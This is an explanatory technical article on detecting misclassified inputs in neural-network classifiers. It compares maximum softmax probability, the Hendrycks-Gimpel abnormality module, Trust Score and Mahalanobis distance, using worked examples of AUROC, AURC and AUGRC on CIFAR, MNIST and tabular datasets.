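# Detecting Misclassified Inputs from a Classifier's Learned Features

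## What a misclassification monitor does and how it is scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "healthy" or "diseased" for a tissue sample. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which sometimes make wrong predictions with high confidence. Misclassification detection is the task of telling wrong predictions from right ones while the classifier is in use and the true labels are not yet known. A monitor is a function that does this by scoring how likely each prediction is to be wrong. Some monitors use only the classifier's output. Others use features, the internal quantities from which the network computes that output. It is an open question whether feature-based monitors catch errors that cannot be detected from the output alone.

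### From an image to a probability

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a classifier small enough to follow from end to end. It is a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and it learned from 45,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, frog and ship. A picture enters as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). Each hidden layer transforms the numbers it receives into a new vector, and that vector is the layer's features. The last hidden layer produces 512 numbers, the penultimate features $h$. A final linear layer then computes ten raw class scores, the logits:

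$$z = Wh + b$$

where $W$ is a 10-by-512 table of learned weights and $b$ holds ten learned offsets. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is that largest value, $\max_k p_k$.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a logit of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 54.6 for cat, 20.1 for dog and 1 for each of the others, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 54.6/82.7, or 0.66. If the cat logit rises to 5, the MSP rises to 0.84. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the overconfidence of neural networks to this fast-growing exponential. Their classifier of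 handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. They still proposed MSP as a baseline monitor, because wrong predictions tend to get lower values than right ones.

### Accepting a prediction or passing it on

To turn confidence scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold. The system accepts predictions whose confidence reaches the threshold and passes the other inputs to a person. This is usually called selective classification. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies it to cervical screening, where the system keeps the most confident fraction of its predictions and defers the rest.

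Coverage is the fraction of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the monitor works, also lowers selective risk. Gogulapati's classifier misclassified 708 of 10,000 test pictures. With MSP as the monitor and a threshold chosen on 1,000 separate labelled pictures, the system accepted 8,480 predictions, of which 175 were wrong, a selective risk of 2.1%. The other 1,520 pictures would go to a person, who would find 533 errors and 987 correct predictions.

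### Wrong, unfamiliar and badly calibrated

Misclassification detection is easy to confuse with two related tasks, partly because researchers often use the same scores for all three. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Calibration is how well a score matches the probability of being correct. For example, a calibrated classifier is correct on 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8.

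*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows two CIFAR-10 pictures for which error detection and OOD detection call for different decisions. One is an ordinary test photograph of a frog that the network labels "ship". An OOD detector should accept it, but a misclassification monitor should reject it. The other is a picture of a cat, brightened so strongly that the same change lowers the network's accuracy across pictures from 94% to 38%. The network still labels this one "cat", so rejecting it as unfamiliar would discard a correct answer. The paper also simulates a perfect OOD detector from the known labels and counts how many classification errors it catches. Even when the unfamiliar inputs belonged to entirely new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, and it caught fewer still for altered pictures. *Can we Defend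 Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, therefore defines a good monitor only by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones. In safety engineering, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats OOD monitoring, the monitoring of model errors and checks on operating conditions as separate, complementary activities.

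The mislabelled frog also shows how error detection differs from calibration. Suppose a monitor gives every prediction of Gogulapati's classifier a confidence of 0.9292, equal to its test accuracy. The scores are perfectly calibrated on that test set, but they can't help detect errors because the frog gets the same score as every other input. Halving every MSP, by contrast, ruins calibration but leaves the order of the predictions unchanged. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, conclude that only filtering predictions requires a good ranking and a threshold set on labelled data, not calibrated scores. In practice, recalibration can still change the ranking. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant, which changes the MSP of different inputs by different amounts. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative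 Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) reports that temperature scaling greatly improved Doctor, an output-based detector, on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but hardly changed the paper's own detector.

OOD detection and calibration can disagree too. In a small numerical example from *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), a model gives two familiar inputs confidences of 0.9 and 0.95, and two unfamiliar ones 0.8 and 0.85. A threshold between 0.85 and 0.9 separates them perfectly. But if the input scored 0.85 belongs to none of the classes the model learned, its chance of a correct label is zero, and the calibration is terrible. Calibration can also be good while OOD detection is poor. If a photograph shows several objects, a low probability for any single label is reasonable, even though the photograph may come from the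 same source as the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found many such photographs in ImageNet, and their uncertainty scores were clearly higher than those of other ImageNet pictures.

### Scoring a ranking by hand

Researchers compare monitors without fixing a threshold by scoring the whole ranking. For example, a monitor might rank ten predictions from most to least confident, with the errors at ranks 6 and 10.

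| Predictions accepted | Last one accepted | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | wrong | 1 | 1/6 |
| 7 | correct | 1 | 1/7 |
| 8 | correct | 1 | 1/8 |
| 9 | correct | 1 | 1/9 |
| 10 | wrong | 2 | 2/10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs. The error at rank 6 is below five correct predictions, and the error at rank 10 is below all eight. So 13 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. A random ranking would average 0.5.

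The last column of the table, plotted against coverage, is the risk-coverage curve. At 80% coverage the system accepts eight predictions and one of them is wrong, a risk of 1/8. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarise the curve by its area, AURC, which is the average of the selective risks $R_k$ after accepting the top $k$ of $n$ predictions:

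$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

Here the ten risks add up to 0.746, so AURC is about 0.075. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), this estimates the expected error rate when the coverage is chosen at random. The formula of Jaeger and colleagues joins the points of the curve with straight lines and would give about 0.065 for the same ranking, so AURC values are comparable only when computed with the same formula.

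No monitor could bring AURC to zero in this example, because the two errors remain at full coverage. The best possible ordering puts them at ranks 9 and 10, for an AURC of (1/9 + 2/10)/10, or 0.031. Excess AURC (e-AURC) is the actual AURC minus this minimum, about 0.043 here.

AURC punishes confident errors severely. An error at rank 1 counts in every selective risk from the first to the last and adds 0.29 to the total, while an error at rank 10 adds 0.01. With errors at ranks 1 and 10, AURC is 0.30; with errors at ranks 5 and 6 it is 0.15, although AUROC is 0.5 both times. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons a few confident failures were enough to make AURC favour the method with both the lower accuracy and the worse ranking, and the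 pictures responsible were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones, so that an error's weight falls by equal steps from rank 1 to rank 10. It can be computed from accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

For errors at ranks 6 and 10 the formula gives 0.05.

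### When the method changes the classifier

A different weakness of AUROC is that it takes the classifier's errors as given. Many methods meant to improve monitoring change how the classifier is trained, which also changes the errors it makes. Suppose such a method damages the classifier in the ten-prediction example, so that the predictions at ranks 8 and 9 also become wrong but the ranking stays the same.

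| | Original classifier | Damaged classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at ranks | 6, 10 | 6, 8, 9, 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| e-AURC (lower is better) | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.129 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The new errors are easy to spot, so AUROC rises, but a user who accepts eight predictions receives twice as many wrong answers as before. AURC reflects this increase. e-AURC does not, because it subtracts the part of the area that the extra errors make unavoidable. Traub and colleagues point out that e-AURC still varies with accuracy, so it is not a clean measure of ranking either.

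Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this kind. ConfidNet, a second network trained to predict errors, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the output over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. But training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had the better AURC, with 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100. Partly for this reason, they recommend AURC as the main metric.

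The problem disappears when every monitor works on the same frozen classifier. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, at equal accuracy, one method's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere if and only if its risk-coverage curve is better everywhere. If the curves cross, the method with the better AUROC can still have the worse AURC.

### Why look at the features

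The final layer of Gogulapati's network computes the logits only from the 512 penultimate features, so two pictures with identical features get identical probabilities. Pictures with different features can also get identical probabilities, because $W$ has only ten rows and the features can therefore move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. MSP then reduces the ten logits to one number. Small changes in the features at right angles to the direction in which MSP changes fastest leave it almost unaffected, which Shin and Kim (2026) call a structural blind spot in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. If the sign of an error lies in one of those directions, MSP will miss it.

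Aviation safety research also supports monitoring a network's internal representation. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists the input, the output and the internal representation as targets for monitoring. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which studies a network that estimates numerical quantities instead of choosing a class, argues that a monitor for the internal representation is still missing. An image can look normal and produce a confident output even when the features that the output normally depends on are absent.

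The information argument alone is not enough reason to use the features, since it also applies to the raw pixels, which contain everything the features do. The features are useful because training tends to group pictures of the same class together, which gives a monitor something to compare a new picture with. The monitor still has to pick out the right signal. Gogulapati scored each prediction by the distance of its features from the average for the predicted class, and this ranked errors worse than MSP did, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.92. That result comes from one simple distance on one trained network, so it is weak evidence of what a better monitor could extract.

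Li and colleagues measured how much useful information in the features a distance can miss, though they studied OOD detection rather than error detection. They started from the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction, and kept only the directions most useful for detecting a given set of unfamiliar pictures. This raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the useful directions differed between sets of pictures, and finding them required examples of the inputs to be detected. In other cases, the features lacked the signal. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, and the distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. If a misclassified picture has the same features as a correctly classified one, no monitor that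 uses only those features can tell them apart.

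## The softmax baseline and the first monitor built on hidden features

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) detects errors in several image and text classifiers. They built a second monitor, the abnormality module, which also uses the network's hidden features. Their paper became the usual baseline for later monitors. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as still hard to outperform. In October 2026, Shin and Kim called MSP the standard failure predictor.

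### How well MSP finds errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel computed the AUROC of MSP on each classifier's test data. They used a small three-layer network for the handwritten digits in MNIST and a much deeper residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained a linear classifier to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

| Data | Error rate | AUROC of MSP | Mean confidence on wrong predictions |
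|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |

Among the image classifiers, AUROC fell as the error rate rose. Five more text classifiers, which sorted documents by subject or labelled words by part of speech, had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far the whole softmax distribution is from uniform, and its results closely tracked those of MSP.

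When errors are rare, a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, so the paper also reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the fraction of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the fraction of all wrong predictions that the monitor flags. On MNIST, AUPR for errors was 0.48, meaning that, averaged over levels of recall, about half of the flagged digits had been classified correctly. A random ranking would have scored only 0.017, the error rate. Because the random score depends on the error rate, AUPR values from different classifiers are hard to compare. AUPR was higher on CIFAR-100, at 0.62, but a random ranking there would have scored 0.21. A classifier that is always wrong would get a perfect AUPR with any monitor, so Hendrycks and Gimpel ask researchers to report accuracy as well.

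### Good rankings from poor probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the predictions, so a classifier can have a high AUROC and still be very confident when it is wrong. The last column of the table shows that the MNIST classifier was 86% confident on average in its errors, yet the AUROC column shows that MSP ranked those errors very well. If a classifier gave every correct prediction a confidence of 0.998 and every wrong one 0.85, its AUROC would be 1. But someone who took 0.85 as a probability would expect 85% of those predictions to be right, when in fact all of them would be wrong.

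In *MNIST Softmax Stats*, a notebook in Hendrycks and Gimpel's released code, one digit classifier had an average confidence of 99.8% on correct predictions and 84.8% on wrong ones, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 0.98.

However, high confidence on errors does not by itself prove bad calibration. If a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 20 of them will be wrong despite having that confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier could therefore match the 80% in the CIFAR-10 row.

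To test calibration, one has to compare the errors with what the confidences imply. If $p$ is the MSP of a prediction and the classifier is calibrated, the prediction is wrong with probability $1-p$. The expected error rate is then the average of $1-p$, and the expected confidence on errors is

$$E[p \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}$$

In the released notebook, $p$ has a mean of 0.9953 and a standard deviation of 0.0380 over the 10,000 test digits. It follows that a calibrated classifier with these confidences would make about 47 errors, with an average confidence of 69% on those errors. The actual classifier made 148 errors, with an average confidence of 85%. Its probabilities were too high, especially on the digits it got wrong, but ranking the digits by them was still useful.

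*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traces such overconfidence to the training objective, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, further training can still improve this objective by raising the network's confidence. During one phase of training on CIFAR-100, the probabilities on test pictures got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Anyone training for accuracy therefore has a reason to continue past the point where the probabilities are best.

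Gogulapati's much more recent network also combined overconfidence with a good MSP ranking. On 1,000 held-out images, its average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy 92.4%. Yet ranking the 10,000 test predictions by MSP put only 8 of the 708 errors in the more confident half. A monitor that uses hidden features has to improve on rankings this good, and overconfidence alone does not show that there is much room for improvement.

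### How the abnormality module works

The abnormality module is a small network that scores how normal an input is. Hendrycks and Gimpel built one for digits and one for speech. The released code for the digit version, *MNIST Abnormality Module*, shows each step.

The classifier has three hidden layers of 256 units. A decoder, which is a network that tries to rebuild the input, branches off from the second hidden layer. It compresses the 256 features to 128 numbers and then expands them to 784, one for each pixel. The classifier and the decoder train together on ordinary digits by minimising

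$$L = 0.9\,L_{\text{class}} + 0.1\,\overline{(x-\hat{x})^2}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $x$ is the picture, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and the bar means an average over the pixels.

After this phase, the weights of the classifier and the decoder stay fixed. Only the scorer is still to be trained. For each picture it receives the ten logits $z$, the 784 squared reconstruction errors and the 256 features $h_2$ of the second hidden layer, and it computes

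$$s = \sigma\big(g(z,\,(x-\hat{x})^2,\,h_2)\big)$$

Here $g$ is a small network with two hidden layers, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. The scorer learns to give 1 to clean digits and 0 to altered ones. About a third of the pictures in each training batch are clean. The others have random noise, blur or a quarter turn. Zeros look much the same when turned, so they get noise instead.

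The reconstruction error is useful because the decoder has learned to rebuild only familiar inputs. Pomerleau used this idea for a self-driving vehicle in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992). His network had too few hidden units to store every detail of a camera image, and training led it to encode common features such as road edges and lane markings. It reconstructed the image poorly when the road had an unusual number of lanes. Pomerleau warned that the extra task might fill the hidden units with details irrelevant to steering, although he saw no loss of performance in his tests. The digit classifiers show no sign of such a loss either, with a test error of 1.46% in the released run with a decoder and 1.48% in the run without one.

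The scorer's training does not depend on whether the classifier's label is right. A clean digit that the classifier gets wrong still has the target 1, and a noisy digit that it gets right still has the target 0.

### Results on speech and digits

The speech version used TIMIT, a corpus of recorded English sentences. The classifier received 11 short frames of sound and predicted the speech sound in the middle frame. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the scorer on clean speech and on speech with synthetic white, pink and brown noise. They tested it on recorded background noise from places such as an airport or a restaurant, and on Chinese speech.

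| Test inputs | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of the module |
|---|---|---|
| Speech with car noise | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Speech with restaurant noise | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Speech with background babble | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Chinese speech | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Average of all nine speech tests | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Average of the five MNIST tests | 0.93 | 1.00 |

In this table, AUROC measures how well a score separates ordinary inputs from unusual ones. The scorer was not trained on the background noises or Chinese, so what it learned generalizes beyond its three training noises.

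For the digit version, the unusual inputs were handwritten characters from other alphabets, letters in printed typefaces, shrunken greyscale photographs and two kinds of pure noise. The module separated all five from MNIST digits almost perfectly. Its training had included digits with Gaussian noise, so pure Gaussian noise was less novel than the other inputs. The printed letters are better evidence because the module was trained without any letters, and AUROC still rose from 0.87 to 1.00.

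### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

These experiments measured out-of-distribution detection, not whether the module finds wrong predictions better than MSP does. The speech results show that the two tasks can differ greatly, because noise barely raised the classifier's error rate, from 29.69% on clean frames to 30.43% on noisy ones.

Suppose a monitor detects the noise perfectly and receives 10,000 clean and 10,000 noisy frames. It rejects all the noisy frames, which removes 3,043 errors but also 6,957 correct predictions. The error rate among the accepted frames is 29.7%, compared with 30.1% for all frames. The monitor's AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions is about 0.504.

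MSP's weaker result in the speech test is therefore not a flaw in it as an error monitor. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the result to the small drop in accuracy. They also tested a recurrent speech network that transcribes whole recordings, and similar noise more than doubled its transcription errors. MSP, computed without the network's special blank symbol, then detected every kind of noise with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The two networks differ in many ways, but the contrast is consistent with MSP responding to how much an input confuses the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that detecting unusual inputs can be important even when they do not confuse the network much.

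The module might still have ranked errors well among ordinary inputs, because the scorer receives both the logits and the features. This would have been easy to check with the released code. *MNIST Abnormality Module* computes the module's score for every test digit and records which digits the classifier labelled correctly, but it compares right with wrong predictions only for softmax scores. MSP had an AUROC of 0.967 in that run. But the module could easily miss an error on an ordinary digit. If someone writes a 4 that looks like a 9, the decoder may reconstruct it well and the scorer may correctly score it as normal, while the classifier gives it the wrong label.

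Even for unusual inputs, the results don't isolate the contribution of the features. MSP is a fixed formula, whereas the scorer was trained on thousands of altered inputs and used the logits as well as the hidden layer and the reconstruction. Some of the gain may come from that training. Hendrycks and Gimpel don't report the fairer comparison between a scorer trained on the logits alone and one trained on the logits and the features, with the same altered examples for both.

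Pomerleau had tested his older monitor against actual mistakes. He drove along a quarter mile of road that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street, and compared the network's steering with a person's at each point. The steering error and the reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92. However, the network had trained on single-lane roads, so both errors rose when the road widened, which may account for much of the correlation. The test was also a single short drive. The result suggests that hidden features can reveal mistakes on unfamiliar roads, but Pomerleau did not compare the reconstruction error with any confidence measure taken from the steering output, so the output might have revealed them too.

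### What Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed next

The paper ends with several ideas for monitors that use hidden features. One is to measure the distance between a new example and others with the same predicted class, and to treat an unusually large distance as a warning. Trust Score, a later monitor, detects errors by comparing distances. Hendrycks and Gimpel also suggest summarising each layer's activations as a vector and feeding these vectors, in layer order, into a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences. The network could learn which progressions through the layers are abnormal. They describe both ideas mainly as ways to find out-of-distribution inputs, and they tested neither. They also propose that monitors output the probability that a prediction is correct, which would require calibration as well as a good ranking.

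Hendrycks and Gimpel also recommend testing new monitors on text as well as images, and comparing each one with MSP computed from the same classifier rather than with the numbers in their paper. Their own revisions show how much MSP's results can depend on the classifier. In the first version, from October 2016, they used a narrower CIFAR-10 network and trained it for 31 passes through the data. It gave random noise an average confidence of 98%, and MSP separated noise from real pictures with an AUROC of 0.84. For the final version they trained a wider network for 50 passes. The average confidence on noise fell to 77%, and the AUROC for separating noise from real pictures rose to 0.97. The AUROC for detecting misclassified pictures was 0.93 both times.

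## Trust Score: comparing distances to training examples

Hendrycks and Gimpel had suggested measuring how far a new example lies from others with the same predicted class. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced an error monitor that also uses the distance to other classes. Its Trust Score is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. Computing the score requires only the predicted label and a set of labelled examples, so it works with any classifier, even one whose internals are hidden. The distances can be between raw inputs or between the features of any layer.

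### Computing the score

The algorithm first removes unusual training examples. For each example $x$ in a class, it finds the radius $r_k(x)$ of the smallest ball around $x$ that contains $k$ examples of that class. A large radius means the example lies in a sparse region. For each class $\ell$, the algorithm discards the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the largest radii and keeps the rest as the set $H_\ell$. Jiang and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation.

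For a new input $x$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$, the Trust Score is

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{\ell \neq \hat{y}} d(x, H_\ell)}{d(x, H_{\hat{y}})}$$

where $d(x, H)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest example in $H$.

Suppose a network has only two features and labels a new picture at position (2, 1) "dog". The nearest cat in the training data is at (2, 3), a distance of 2. An outlying dog is at (3, 1), a distance of 1, and the next nearest dog is at (6, 1), a distance of 4. Without the filter, the score would be 2/1, or 2, and the label would look reliable. Once the filter has discarded the outlying dog, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The picture lies closer to the cats than to the remaining dogs, so the label may be wrong.

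A score below 1 means that the nearest remaining example has a different label from the predicted one, so the classifier disagrees with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example. Because the score is a ratio, it does not measure how far the input is from the examples. Distances of 2 and 1 give a score of 2, as do distances of 200 and 100. An input unlike anything in the training data can therefore get the same score as an ordinary one.

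### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the score indicates whether a classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label for an input and so makes the fewest possible errors on average.

The theorem assumes that each class lies mostly on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Some examples may be noise that lies off the surface, as long as the filter discards a larger fraction of the examples than the fraction that is noise. The dense region of each class must have a reasonably clear edge and must not become arbitrarily thin. There must also be enough independently drawn training examples, including some from every class.

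The most important assumption is that distance is informative about the label. For some margin $\gamma$, whenever the distance from an input to class A's dense region is less than $1-\gamma$ times its distance to class B's, A must be the more probable label. With a very large training set, the theorem then says, with high probability and for all inputs and classifiers at once:

- If $\xi < 1-\gamma$, the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier.
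- If $1/\xi < 1-\gamma$, the two agree.

With a margin of 0.2, the theorem guarantees disagreement for scores below 0.8 and agreement for scores above 1.25. It does not cover scores in between, and a correction term widens this range for smaller training sets.

A prediction can agree with the best classifier and still be wrong. Suppose 70% of the people who write a certain ambiguous shape mean a 9 and 30% mean a 4. The best prediction is 9, and it is wrong 30% of the time. A classifier that predicts 9 may get a high Trust Score for every one of these errors. Jiang and colleagues say their theorem does not guarantee that the score can predict misclassification. The score instead identifies cases where the classifier makes "an unreasonable decision".

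The limitation matters more when the distances are between learned features, because the theorem then refers to the best classifier that uses only those features, and even that classifier cannot distinguish inputs with identical features.

### Results on tables and images

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that is mostly tables of measurements. On each, they trained a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a logistic regression, which separates classes with a linear boundary. They measured the share of correct predictions among those with the highest scores, and the share of errors among those with the lowest. Trust Score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence, and it also beat a similar ratio that compares the two nearest classes without using the predicted label.

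These clear gains show that the training data can reveal errors that a classifier's confidence misses. They are not evidence about learned features, because the distances were between rows of the tables, and a random forest has no hidden layers.

Trust Score's advantage over confidence also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. Jiang and colleagues compared the two at successive stages of training a network on small images of digits, and Trust Score performed better throughout. The gap probably narrowed because a more accurate classifier makes fewer of the unreasonable decisions that Trust Score can detect.

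The experiments on larger image collections used features from convolutional networks, which had accuracies of 99.1% on MNIST, 95.5% on the house numbers of SVHN, 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. They skipped the filter to save time, and choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation did not help. Trust Score gave little or no improvement over the classifier's confidence, and the paper calls CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". The CIFAR-100 result shows that Trust Score does not necessarily help when the classifier is weak. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, which may make the nearest distances less reliable.

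A later comparison found more mixed results, even on tabular data. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested confidence and Trust Score on three tabular data sets. Each cell below gives the AUROC of confidence, followed by that of Trust Score.

| Classifier | Letter recognition | Satellite images | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.65 / 0.62 |
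| Random forest | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| Neural network | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.60 |

Trust Score performed best in three of the nine cases, two of them with logistic regression. A linear boundary cannot follow a complicated arrangement of classes, so nearby examples can contain information that the classifier could not use. A random forest can use much more of it. Trust Score did worst on credit card default, probably because customers with similar records often behave differently, which makes the nearest example weak evidence of the right label.

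On images, Trust Score raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 on MNIST and from 0.84 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10, and made no difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The CIFAR-10 gain and the earlier, apparently conflicting result both fit the pattern of gains shrinking as classifiers become more accurate. Judging by their precision figures, Xiong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was right only about 80% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the network of Jiang and colleagues.

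Xiong and colleagues also tested whether nearest neighbours add information to the classifier's probabilities, a comparison that was missing for the abnormality module. Their own monitor, NeighborAgg, is a small network trained on held-out data to predict the correct label from the classifier's probabilities and the new example's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class. They trained a second version on the probabilities alone. The full version was better on all seven tabular data sets in this test, so the neighbours did add information. But here, too, the neighbours were rows of the original tables, not learned features.

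### Why high dimension weakens distances

Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because each dimension adds random variation. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 4 in one feature, and all $D$ features vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random examples averages $2D$ if they are from the same class and $2D + 16$ if they are from different classes.

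With two features, these averages are 4 and 20, which are easy to tell apart. With 512 features, they are 1,024 and 1,040, and the difference of 16 is small compared with the standard deviation of each squared distance, which is about 64. The classifier's linear layer avoids this problem because it can give the 511 useless features zero weight. Using only the informative feature, it would misclassify about 2% of examples.

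The error bounds of Jiang and colleagues show a related problem. The algorithm needs enough examples to fill the space before it can identify the dense region of a class. With $n$ examples, one term of the bound on its error shrinks only as $n^{-1/(2D)}$, so halving that term takes $2^{2D}$ times as many examples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and about a trillion times as many in twenty. If the data lie on or near a surface of dimension $d$, the bound depends on $d$ instead of $D$, even though the algorithm is not given the surface. This may help with images, whose features probably vary in far fewer than 512 independent ways.

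High dimension cannot fully explain the weak image results. Jiang and colleagues reduced the last hidden layer to 20 dimensions by keeping the directions of greatest variation, and the score performed about the same. It also made little difference whether they computed distances in the hidden layer or in the logits. The hidden layer should have done better if it contained a strong sign of error that was detectable from nearest-neighbour distances but missing from the logits.

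### Mahalanobis distance and density

The Mahalanobis distance reduces the effect of random variation by giving less weight to directions in which the features normally vary a lot. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used it to detect unfamiliar inputs and adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered to fool the classifier. They compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features in each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features vary together around those means. The confidence score for an input with features $h$ is

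$$M(h) = \max_c \, -(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

or minus the squared distance to the nearest class. Their full method makes a small change to the input that raises this score, then combines the scores of several layers. The weights for the layers come from training on ordinary inputs and on examples of unfamiliar or adversarial ones, so the method learns to detect unusual inputs and not errors. With a CIFAR-10 network and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, MSP had an AUROC of 0.90, the distance alone 0.94 and the full method 0.99.

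The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ can cause problems in high dimensions. If the training features do not vary in some direction, the inverse does not exist. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this is common and that a pseudo-inverse is then used instead. The pseudo-inverse gives such directions no weight, so the score cannot detect inputs that are unusual only in those directions. If the features vary very slightly in a direction, the inverse exists but gives that direction a very large weight, which can magnify noise.

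*Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) describes such a failure in OpenPhenom, a network for images of cells. Its 2,304 features had only about four effective dimensions of variation within a class. They separated cell types about as well as the features of DINOv3, a general image network, but Mahalanobis scoring gave a weaker signal than ordinary distance. This kind of scoring needs meaningful distances throughout the feature space, while a classifier can rely on a few directions that separate the classes.

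There is also a mathematical reason to expect overlap between the Mahalanobis distance and softmax. Lee and colleagues start from the assumption that the features in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, with the same covariance for all classes. If $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the squared distances to two equally common classes, then

$$\log\frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(b \mid h)} = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_b - M_a)$$

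The term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ appears in both distances and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves a linear function of the features, like the difference between two logits. Under this model, comparing an input's distances to different classes gives a monitor no information that an ideal softmax classifier has not already used. Only the input's distance from all the classes can add new information.

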